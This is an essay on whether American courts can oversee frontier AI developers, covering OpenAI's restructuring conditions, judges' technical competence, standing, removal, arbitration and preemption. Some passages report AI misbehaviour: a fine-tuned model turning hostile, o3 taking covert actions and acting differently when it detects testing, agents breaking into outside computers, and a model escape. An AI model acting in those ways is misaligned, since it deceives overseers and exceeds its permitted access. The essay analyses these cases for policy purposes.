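OpenAI has already accepted some outside conditions on how it handles safety without a court order. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit registered in Delaware and based in California, and both states' attorneys general supervise charities. Either could have sued to stop OpenAI when it wanted to turn its business into a company that could raise money from investors more easily. OpenAI was also short of time, because SoftBank could cut a planned investment by billions of dollars if the change was not complete by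 the end of 2025.

The attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, used this position to bargain. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In September, soon after the Raines sued over their son's death, Jennings and Bonta wrote to OpenAI that its safeguards for young users had not worked. They allowed the restructuring to go ahead in October on several conditions:

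- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.
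- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release is close to what Florida wants from "approved guardrails". Jennings and Bonta could get the company to agree to it because the company wanted their consent. It would have been very hard to win at trial, because a judge would have needed a legal wrong that justified rewriting the duties of a company's directors.

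But the committee belongs to the organization that controls OpenAI, so it is not a third party in Florida's sense. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The conditions cover who decides whether a model is safe but set no standard for the decision. They are also harder to enforce than a consent decree, because no court adopted them as an order. If OpenAI broke a condition, an attorney general would have to sue and win before a judge could threaten the company with contempt. The committee's power to stop a release would not have prevented the July escape either.

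Other states would struggle to repeat this with other developers. Jennings and Bonta had leverage because OpenAI was converting a charity's business and needed to close the deal quickly. Anthropic, Google and Meta have never been charities, so an attorney general who wants similar promises from them must first find a law they have broken.

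## Do judges know enough to supervise AI?

If a judge orders a developer to submit its models to outside testing, someone has to decide whether the tests are any good, and few judges could do that alone. Judges have supervised technical industries before by appointing experts, and a federal judge in Idaho examined a state's computer formula closely enough to get it replaced. They have done worse at predicting where a technology is going and at protecting people who are affected by an order but aren't part of the case. With AI, appointing experts doesn't settle whether a model is safe, because the experts disagree about how to measure that.

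### The case against judges

The classic argument comes from the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he wrote that courts work well when each side can bring evidence and arguments on a definite question, but badly on "polycentric" problems, in which each decision changes all the others. He compared these problems to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension everywhere. One of his examples was a will that left a collection of paintings equally to two museums. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the two sides cannot sensibly argue about one painting at a time.

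Training an AI model to change one behavior can also change others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. A judge who ordered a developer to change one behavior could not assume that the others would stay the same.

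Fuller conceded that nearly every case is polycentric to some degree. Suppose a court holds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the other crossings are like it, the ruling implies that the railway should build underpasses along the whole line, and blasting accidents during construction might kill more people than would die at crossings with only warning signs. His objection therefore applies to damages as well as injunctions, although a developer that has to pay damages can choose how to change its model.

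In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and social scientist, studied the consequences of four American rulings. He argued that judges make general rules from whichever cases reach them, and that those cases are often unusual. For example, the Supreme Court gave children new rights in juvenile court after an Arizona judge had committed a 15-year-old for up to six years over an obscene phone call. Horowitz also found that judges learn little about the effects of their rulings. In 1971 a federal judge ordered Washington, D.C., to equalize spending on teachers across its elementary schools. By Horowitz's account, the city complied largely by moving specialists, such as music and reading teachers, from school to school, which did little for the poorer pupils the order was meant to help.

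Suits over chatbots are unrepresentative in the same way. Many concern a user in a crisis, so judges learn little from them about the far larger number of people who use the same chatbot for homework or work. Cavanagh and Sarat, in *Thinking About Courts*, object that critics such as Horowitz base their theories on a handful of "worst" cases and underestimate how well courts invent new procedures. The complaint about the choice of cases is fair, since Horowitz's book faults judges for generalizing from odd cases, but it doesn't show that the cases judges see are typical.

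In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether judges are competent to set emissions limits. Several states, New York City and three land trusts had asked a federal judge to cap the carbon dioxide emissions of five power companies, which together produced about a tenth of the country's total, and to lower the cap every year for at least a decade. Writing for the Court, Justice Ginsburg rejected the request because the Clean Air Act left such limits to EPA, and added that EPA was better equipped to set them. An agency can commission studies, invite comments from anyone and consult state regulators, while a judge has only the evidence the parties present. A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other trial judges, so similar power plants could have ended up with different limits.

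An agency's open procedure may matter as much as its scientists. *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025) cites the view that some courts defer to agencies mainly because agencies reach decisions through an elaborate and fairly democratic process. Even if a judge hires an excellent engineer, the court still won't have heard from everyone its order will affect.

But the ruling depended on Congress having chosen an agency, which it has not done for frontier AI. The opinion also understates what judges can do. It cites *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper*, in which the Supreme Court itself ordered smelters in Tennessee to reduce fumes that were killing trees and crops in Georgia. In 1915 the justices appointed a scientist from Vanderbilt University to inspect one of the plants and set a daily limit on its sulfur emissions, with a stricter limit in the growing season.

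### Borrowing expertise

A federal judge can appoint an expert witness who works for neither side, but few do. A survey published in 1993 by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, found that only about one trial judge in five had ever done so. The best-known example is from the thousands of suits that blamed silicone breast implants for diseases of the immune system. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to review the research, and two years later they reported that it did not support the claim. By then Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had filed for bankruptcy. The scientists could answer the question because other researchers had studied large numbers of women with implants. A panel asked how often the next AI model will escape from its developer's control would have no comparable studies to review.

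Judges also consult the center's manual on scientific evidence. The Daily Climate reported that the center removed a chapter on climate science, about 90 pages long, from the manual's newest edition after Republican attorneys general complained that the chapter was biased. A chapter on AI risk could draw similar complaints from either side.

A special master can do more than an expert witness, but a judge can't hand the whole case to one. In 1997 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson had to decide whether Microsoft had violated an earlier consent decree by building its web browser into Windows. He appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who studied the internet, as special master. An appeals court removed Lessig because deciding the case was the judge's own job. Jackson also tested Microsoft's claim that Windows would not work properly without the browser. He had someone uninstall it, which took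 less than 90 seconds and left Windows running. Microsoft replied that this removed little more than the icon and left most of the browser's code in place. A judge who tried out a chatbot for an afternoon could be misled in much the same way.

Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the judge who later supervised Microsoft, had better help. The 2002 judgment in *United States v. Microsoft*, a broader antitrust case, created a technical committee of three software experts. Microsoft chose one, the government chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid the committee, which could read the company's source code, interview its employees and hire engineers.

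Most of the committee's work concerned the requirement that Microsoft license the protocols its own server software used to communicate with Windows, and give competitors documentation good enough to build on. The committee's engineers tested the documents by trying to write software from them, and kept finding gaps. In 2006 Microsoft began rewriting the documents. The judgment was supposed to last five years, but Kollar-Kotelly kept extending it, largely because of delays in the documentation, and it ended in May 2011 after eight and a half years.

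The committee caught errors that no judge would have noticed. It had a clear test, which was whether an engineer could build working software from the documents. But the judgment barred the parties from using the committee's findings as evidence, so its work helped the government negotiate with Microsoft more than it helped the judge rule. And by 2011 the main threat to Windows came from smartphones and websites, which relied little on the protocols the engineers had spent years documenting.

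### Judge Mehta's crystal ball

Judge Amit Mehta had to deal with this kind of change in the middle of a case because of generative AI. In August 2024, he ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. At the 2023 trial, no witness had testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. At the 2025 hearing on remedies, the first witness put generative AI at the center of the case, according to Tech Policy Press's *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*.

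In his ruling on remedies that September, Mehta wrote that he had to "gaze into a crystal ball and look to the future", which was "[n]ot exactly a judge's forte" (PBS, *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case*). He also wrote that judges "are neither economic nor industry experts" and should design remedies with "a healthy dose of humility" (Rinehart (2025), in *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*).

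He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying other companies to distribute its search engine. Instead, he ordered it to share some of its search data and results with competitors, and he created a technical committee to help the government enforce the order. He also allowed for his forecast being wrong. MLex quotes him as "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if the other remedies do not restore competition.

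The details took another three months. Mehta's opinion in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment in December, shows how he worked through a technical dispute over which AI products the order should cover. The government's definition covered anything that uses generative AI, including features in Gmail and Google Photos. Google's list might have covered only its Gemini and Assistant products. Mehta used the government's wording but added a phrase of Google's that limited it to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. To decide this, he needed to understand what the products were for, but not how the models worked.

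Mehta also had to decide how to stop a company from posing as a competitor to get Google's data. The government wanted to audit companies that looked suspicious. Mehta chose yearly recertification because the damage might already be done by the time an audit began. A plaintiff who wants an AI developer to test models before releasing them could use the same reasoning. But Mehta also insisted that "[t]here can be no remedy absent a factual basis to support it", and he rejected several of the government's proposals for lack of evidence. Plaintiffs who fear a disaster that has never happened will find that standard hard to meet.

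Neither side accepted the outcome. In July 2026 the government told an appeals court that Mehta should not have let Google keep sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google has asked the same court to throw out the finding that it broke the law (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). They jointly requested oral argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are also back before Mehta, where Google complains that the government wants measures beyond his order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

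In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to break up Google, in a separate advertising technology case. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief" because she ordered Google to make its products work closely with those of its rivals. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both judges found that Google broke the law and then let it keep its competitive weapons. He works for an advocacy group that filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. Federal enforcers have now failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

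Judges who doubt their own expertise may therefore choose remedies that require more of it. If Mehta had ordered Google to sell Chrome, he would have had little to supervise after the sale. Under the order he chose, somebody must decide for years which companies qualify as competitors and what data they should get. *Behavioral Antitrust Realism* argues that his ruling completes a long shift that has made supervising a monopolist's conduct the main remedy rather than a fallback.

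### Two tests on computer systems

*K.W. v. Armstrong* is the best example of a judge evaluating an algorithm. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Many of those budgets fell sharply in 2011, and the state would not explain why because it considered the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, and Judge Lynn Winmill ordered the state to disclose the formula.

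The plaintiffs' experts could then check how the state had built the formula. Officials had used records of past spending to predict what each person would need, but they had to throw out about two thirds of the records because of errors or gaps. In its own tests, the state had also found differences between regions that it couldn't explain. In 2016 Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated the constitutional right to due process.

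The judge didn't have to work out the right budget for anyone. In a settlement he approved the following year, the state agreed to develop a new method with outside experts and advice from the people it would affect, and to restore budgets in the meantime. Developing the new method took years longer than planned.

The case suggests that a judge can recognize bad evidence about a system without being able to build a better system. A developer's safety claims can have the same ordinary flaws, such as discarded data, too few trials or a test that nobody checked against real use. But Idaho's formula was simple enough for an expert to recalculate a budget by hand, and nobody can recalculate a frontier model's answer that way. Winmill could also rely on due process because the defendant was a state. A private developer's customers would need some other legal right to an explanation.

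An order in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI turned out less well. News publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they worried that people who used it to get around paywalls would delete their conversations. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

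Courts routinely order companies to keep evidence, but this order affected hundreds of millions of people, some of whom had told ChatGPT about their health, their marriages or their employers' secrets and then deleted the conversation. Enterprise customers were exempt. Wang refused to let a user join the case to object. Fuller had warned about this situation, in which a ruling between two parties affects people who have no chance to offer evidence.

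The court eventually narrowed its demands. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement, though it had to keep the logs it had already saved. Wang later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. A statistician might have suggested a sample at the start. Judges who order AI companies to keep or hand over records for safety reasons will face the same conflict with privacy, and they could reduce it by appointing someone to represent users before they rule.

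### Setting goals and revising the rules

The Columbia law professors Charles Sabel and William Simon have the most developed answer to the charge that judges know too little. In *Destabilization Rights* (2004), they argue that judges supervising schools, prisons and police had gradually replaced detailed rules with orders that state a goal and let the defendant decide how to reach it. The two sides agree on how to measure progress, the defendant reports the results, and everyone revises the rules in response. The judge mainly declares that the current situation cannot continue, which forces the parties to negotiate. If they fail to agree, the judge can impose terms that neither wants.

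Sabel and Simon reply to Fuller that ordinary lawsuits also have effects far beyond the parties. A negligence ruling can raise the price of a product or redirect a whole industry's research, yet critics usually object to the particular legal rule rather than to courts hearing negligence cases. Fuller thought polycentric problems could be solved by contract, as when a lawyer for one of the museums in his example said they would work it out between them. A negotiated order takes this approach, and the Meta settlement, with its independent auditor, is partly such an order.

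Sabel and Simon admit that the method has limits. If a bad practice is easy to describe, a judge should just forbid it, as judges did with torture in prisons. They also call their evidence inconclusive and based on casual observation. Their theory covers public institutions that voters can't correct, and they expect competition to discipline private companies. That would be a poor assumption about frontier AI, since competition is one reason developers rush. But courts also restructure private companies in bankruptcy, and *Courts As Institutional Reformers* (2017) argues that this work increasingly resembles the supervision of public institutions.

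The method needs a good measure of success. Texas's first test under its school accountability system rewarded rote learning, so teachers told pupils that area was "about multiplication" and perimeter was "about addition". After complaints, teachers and officials produced a new test that required pupils to understand the concepts. Sabel and Simon treat this as a success because the measure improved once people saw how schools were gaming it.

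With AI, gaming of the measure can be hard to detect. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also identified more often that it was being tested, and it took fewer covert actions when it did, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. A judge who had ordered such training and saw only the two percentages would probably conclude that the order had worked.

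Simple counts can mislead too. Suppose a judge orders two developers to report how often their AI agents break into outside computers. The first reports two break-ins per ten million tasks, and the second reports five. If the first developer's monitoring catches only 20% of break-ins and the second's catches 90%, the true rates are about ten and six, so the first developer's agents break in more often despite its lower reported count. The judge could correct for this by having an evaluator stage harmless break-ins to measure what share each developer detects. That works for events an evaluator can imitate, but nobody knows how to stage a convincing version of a model that hides its intentions for months.

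Sabel and Simon also want courts to compare institutions with their peers, so that the worst can learn from the best. Texas has more than a thousand school districts to compare, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they keep many of their methods secret. Sabel and Simon found that nobody had yet developed figures good enough for such comparisons even for police and prisons. The suit against five developers could help by giving a single judge comparable reports from most of the leading American companies.

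The biggest difficulty is that this method relies on learning from mistakes. A school that used a bad test for three years did its pupils some harm, and then the state replaced the test. If a court let a developer try out safeguards against the release of a biological weapon and they failed, there might be no chance to try again. For dangers of that size, a judge would need to set some precautions in advance and allow only those changes that an outside evaluator had examined. Revisable orders are better suited to frequent, survivable harms, such as break-ins by AI agents or bad advice to distressed users.

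### Specialized tribunals

Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, thinks AI disputes may need their own forum. In *Law at the speed of innovation* (2025), she points out that judges are generalists with crowded schedules who can't investigate every new technology that comes before them. She suggests three designs for a tribunal whose members would be trained in how AI systems work and fail.

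One model is the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which Congress created in 1970 to hear disputes between employers and the Labor Department over workplace safety citations. Dominguez Braswell doubts that this model is broad enough for AI. The commission also relies on safety standards that someone else writes, and there are no comparable federal standards for frontier models. India's National Green Tribunal, where scientists sit beside judges, likewise applies environmental laws that parliament had already passed. The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the US securities regulator seeks to fine someone for fraud, that person has a right to a jury. Congress therefore probably couldn't send ordinary claims for damages against AI companies to an agency's judges.

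Her second design is a tribunal that hears a case only if both sides agree. It might suit two companies that want a quick answer about a contract. A developer facing a bereaved family or a state attorney general would agree only if it expected to do better there than in front of a jury, and the family would then prefer the jury.

The third design is the most practical. An ordinary court would keep the case but send technical questions to the tribunal for nonbinding answers. A judge could ask whether a developer's tests support its claim that an agent can't leave a contained environment, then decide what the law requires. The tribunal would build up knowledge from case to case, which a special master appointed for one suit cannot do. Finding independent members could be as hard as finding expert witnesses willing to testify against the industry. Judges could start without waiting for Congress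 by appointing one panel of experts for a group of related suits, as Pointer did with the implant cases, and making the parties share the cost.

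## Which courts have power over AI developers?

Before a judge can appoint experts to examine a model, a plaintiff has to bring the developer into that judge's court and keep it there. This is easiest for state attorneys general who sue under state law in their own state's courts, and hardest for private plaintiffs who fear a future catastrophe, especially in federal court. There, they must show that the harm is imminent and will fall on them. Federal law could still take many of these cases away from state courts, and a climate suit that the U.S. Supreme Court heard in October 2026 may affect how easily that happens.

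### Standing to sue over a shared risk

To have standing in a federal court, a plaintiff needs an injury that is concrete, personal and either past or imminent. The defendant must have caused it, and a court order must be able to help.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a federal surveillance program. They thought it was likely to pick up their calls to clients and sources abroad, and some had paid to fly overseas and talk in person instead. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing to sue, because a future injury had to be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on guesses about what the government would do. The travel costs did not help, because people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that isn't certainly impending.

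In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The bureau had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court let those people collect damages. The other 6,332 could not, because a false label that stayed in the bureau's files had not yet hurt them. The Court said that people at risk of future harm can still seek an injunction, but only if the risk is imminent and substantial.

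A plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe has to predict a chain of events like the one in *Clapper*: the developer builds a dangerous model, the safeguards fail, the model escapes or a criminal gets hold of it, nobody stops it in time, and the plaintiff is among the victims. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of happening, given the steps before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%.

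Federal courts have sometimes accepted much smaller risks as grounds to sue. In 2006 an appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the rule, each person had a lifetime chance of roughly one in 200,000 of getting a nonfatal skin cancer. But the group had nearly half a million members, and the court reasoned that two to four of them would probably get one. This reasoning fails for a catastrophe that would hit everybody or nobody. If its probability is 1%, the chance that it will hurt at least one member of a group is at most 1%, however many members the group has.

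The Constitution's standing rule does not apply to state courts, and many states have looser rules. California's Unfair Competition Law, the basis of the four nonprofits' suit against five developers, once let anyone sue on the public's behalf. Voters changed that in 2004, after some lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses. A private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

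The nonprofits cite the resources they diverted to AI risks as that loss. They have a good precedent in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's supreme court held that a doctors' association could sue an insurer after the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from groups opposed to an abortion drug and said that an organization cannot create standing through its own spending. The nonprofits therefore have a plausible case for standing in San Francisco but a poor one in any federal court. Even in San Francisco, the developers can answer that Aetna had already adopted its policy, while much of what the nonprofits fear has not happened.

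Attorneys general avoid most of these obstacles to suing. California's attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost money. Florida's consumer protection statute authorizes the state's attorney general to sue in the public interest, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on that power.

### State or federal court

A defendant can usually move a case from state to federal court, a step called removal, if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court. Large companies tend to want removal, partly because they fear that state courts will favor a local plaintiff and partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, makes both points about a Minnesota solar company's libel suit against Google over an AI-generated statement. Google had a right to removal but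 lost it by requesting it too late.

A defendant can remove a case from state to federal court on the ground that the two sides come from different states and the case is worth more than $75,000. A defendant sued in its home state cannot use this ground, which helps explain why so many families have sued OpenAI in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters. The ground also does not apply when a state is the plaintiff, because a state is not a citizen of any state. To remove a case brought by an attorney general, a developer therefore usually has to show that it arises under federal law.

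OpenAI tried this in Florida, where Attorney General Uthmeier had sued it in Highlands County under the state's consumer protection act and common law, the law that judges make. Among other things, he alleged that ChatGPT collected data from children under 13 in violation of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. OpenAI argued that this raised a federal question and moved the case to the federal court in Fort Pierce, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. On July 10 the state asked her to send it back. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that the state said it was not suing under the federal act and had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. The state said the alleged violations were only one of several reasons it considered OpenAI's conduct unfair or deceptive. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In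 State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reports that the state also called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay.

The federal court sent the case back to state court in September on two grounds, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The first was that a state consumer protection claim does not become federal just because the plaintiff cites a violation of federal law to prove it. The Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1986 in a suit by families who blamed a drug for birth defects. The suit remained an ordinary negligence case even though the families claimed that the drug's label broke federal rules.

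The second ground was that "complete preemption" does not apply. In ordinary preemption, the company argues as a defense that federal law overrides the state's claim, and a state judge can decide whether that is right. Complete preemption means that Congress has replaced state law on a subject so thoroughly that any claim about it is federal, whatever the plaintiff calls it. The Supreme Court has found this in only a few statutes, such as the one on employee benefit plans.

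The ruling decided only where the case will proceed, not whether OpenAI did anything wrong. OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that the federal privacy act limits what Florida can claim. But it probably can't appeal the ruling, because Congress has barred most appeals of orders that return a case to state court.

Florida benefited considerably from leaving the federal act out of its claims. It had sued Meta directly under the same act, and a federal judge held that such a suit generally must be heard where the defendant is located, which for Meta meant Northern California (Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*).

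One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind others, but other federal judges have ruled the same way in similar cases. A judge in New York returned the state attorney general's suit over a data breach at an Allstate company to state court, partly because a preemption defense does not create federal jurisdiction (Duane Morris' *New York State Court of Mind* (2025)). In the same month as the Florida ruling, another judge sent back a suit that Oklahoma had brought under state pollution and nuisance law to stop an aluminum smelter (Mealey's *Federal Judge Remands Oklahoma Smelter Project Suit To State Court* (2026)). The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 therefore have a good chance of keeping their cases in their own courts.

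Developers can't use removal to exploit the stricter federal standing rule either. A federal judge who finds that the plaintiff in a removed case lacks standing must return the case to state court instead of dismissing it.

### Arbitration clauses

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose rulings are usually confidential and set no precedent. A 1925 federal law requires courts to enforce these clauses, and since 2011 the Supreme Court has let companies use them to block class actions. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included an arbitration clause, with 30 days to opt out.

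An arbitration clause binds users who had fair notice of the terms and clearly accepted them, for example by clicking a button next to a visible link. Children are harder to bind, because a minor can usually cancel a contract. A Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character Technologies had sought arbitration under terms her son had accepted at 15. When a user has died, whether the clause binds the family depends on the state. California courts generally treat a wrongful death claim as the family's own, so the user's contract doesn't control it. Florida's supreme court held in 2013 that a nursing home resident's arbitration agreement bound his heirs.

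People who never used the product haven't accepted its terms, so the victims of a shooting or a cyberattack can go to court even if the attacker had agreed to arbitrate. Suppliers may also be unable to rely on the arbitration clause. A federal judge in California refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration, though Microsoft got their antitrust claim dismissed, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

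These clauses usually do not bind governments, for the same reason. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing his employer, even to win money for him. In 2022, a California appeals court applied this reasoning to a suit by San Diego's city attorney against the delivery company Instacart over its treatment of workers who had signed such agreements. Arbitration therefore mostly keeps adult users' claims out of court. That still makes it harder for courts to set standards for AI, since ordinary users are the most likely to notice a common fault.

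### Developers in other states and countries

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. Anyone can sue a company over anything in the state where it is incorporated or headquartered. Elsewhere, the claim has to relate to what the company does in that state. *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) made this fairly easy to show. Ford had sold the car in another state, but it advertised and sold the same model in Montana, where the crash happened, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that this was enough. A developer that sells subscriptions in Florida will struggle to argue that a Florida court has no power over it when its chatbot harms a Floridian.

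Foreign developers can more easily argue that a state's courts have no power over them. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker sued a British company whose metal-cutting machine had severed four of his fingers. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear the case, because the company had sold its machines through an American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey in particular. A Chinese developer with paying customers in a state would probably lose this argument, but one that only posts a model online for anyone to download might win.

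A plaintiff who wins a judgment against a foreign company may still be unable to enforce it. An American judge can seize the company's money in the United States or bar its American subsidiary from offering the model. If the company has no money or staff in the country, it can ignore an injunction, and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce one.

A court can order a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to take down its own copy, but it can't retrieve the copies other people have already saved. A California appeals court faced this problem in 2004, when it lifted an injunction against a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs because the program had spread so widely that there was no evidence of a trade secret left to protect. To do much good, an order about open weights has to come before release, when the evidence of harm is weakest. Damages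 awarded after release could still make the developer more careful with its next model.

### Could one state's judge set a national rule?

*Trump v. CASA* (2025) limits how many people a federal injunction can protect. Several federal judges had issued nationwide injunctions against President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, and the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably lack the power to do this. An injunction may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but other people may benefit only incidentally. Plaintiffs can still seek to represent a whole class.

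If three families ask a federal judge to make a chatbot safer for all teenagers, the developer can now argue that changing the settings on three accounts would be enough. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion also gives an example that helps plaintiffs. If someone sues a neighbor over loud music, the only order that would work is to turn the music down, which benefits the whole street. Some faults in an AI model also can't be fixed for the plaintiff alone. For example, a company can't stop its agents from breaking into one plaintiff's computers by retraining the model only for that plaintiff.

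*CASA* interprets a 1789 statute on federal courts, so it doesn't restrict state judges, but they face a different limit. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury calculated damages from the number of repainted cars that BMW had sold as new across the country. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish BMW for sales that were lawful in other states. OpenAI could make a similar objection to Florida's request to halt the development of new models, since most of that work takes place elsewhere. The state's original complaint was narrower, asking the court to end the unlawful practices "in the State of Florida". The objection would be weaker in a California court, because people who work in that state make many of the decisions about training.

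A state can, however, set conditions for selling a product within its borders, even if producers elsewhere have to change their practices. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, but the state produces almost none of it. An order that barred OpenAI from offering an untested model in Florida would look more like the pork law than the Alabama verdict.

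How far an order spreads then depends on whether the developer can obey it in one state only.

| Order from one state's court | Can the developer limit it to that state? | Probable effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No romantic chats with minors | Yes, by checking age and location | Small, unless separate versions cost too much |
| Outside testing before release in the state | Partly, by releasing there later or not at all | Large, because the test covers the model that everyone uses |
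| Public reports of break-ins by AI agents | Only if it can separate incidents by state | Large, because anyone can read the reports |
| No training of more capable models | No | Total for that developer |

Developers train a model once and can then adjust it for different customers with filters, instructions and account settings. They can therefore comply with a court order about a chatbot's behavior by changing it only for users in that court's jurisdiction, but an order about training or testing will usually affect users elsewhere too.

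The developer can also leave the state, as Meta threatened to do in New Mexico. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year in the United States, spread evenly by population. Florida has about 7% of the population, so it would account for $1.4 billion of that revenue. The company would pay $50 million for outside tests to stay there, and its customers in the other 49 states would get the tested model too. But it would leave rather than accept a one-year halt that cost it $10 billion, if leaving let it avoid the order. A single state's judge can probably set a national rule on testing or disclosure, because obeying costs much less than losing the state's customers, but probably can't stop development.

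### What the president and Congress can override

Federal law can preempt state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, but an executive order alone usually cannot. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to obey an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to make state courts comply.

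President Trump's executive order of December 2025 on state AI laws also does not cancel any state statute or negligence claim. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, and asked agencies to consider national standards. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or a federal statute, and an agency can override state law only with authority from Congress. Lena Kempe, a lawyer writing for Bloomberg Law, concluded in January 2026 that the order does not let AI companies avoid the courts.

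Congress could protect AI developers from state tort suits, and small differences in wording would decide how much of tort law survived. The federal boat safety act bars states from enforcing a different "law or regulation" on boat equipment. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a man whose wife had been killed by a boat's propeller could still sue the engine's maker for not fitting a guard. The federal act on medical devices bars different state "requirements". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held 8–1 that this word covers the duties that tort law imposes, and a patient injured by a federally approved catheter lost his case. A federal AI act that barred different state "requirements" could end most suits over a model's design if it also set safety requirements of its own. If the act made AI claims exclusively federal, developers could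 also move the attorneys general's cases to federal court, which OpenAI tried and failed to do in Florida.

### The climate case before the Supreme Court

*Suncor v. Boulder County* concerns whether federal law can block state tort suits over a global harm even if no clause explicitly blocks them. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor for local damage from climate change. Their claims include nuisance, trespass and conspiracy. The companies failed to move the case to federal court, as Courthouse News recounts, and then argued that federal law barred the suit. Colorado's supreme court rejected that argument in May 2025 by five votes to two, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports the companies.

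In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and told the parties to also address whether it had jurisdiction (U.S. Supreme Court, *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County*, 2026). It heard the case on October 5 and had not ruled by early December.

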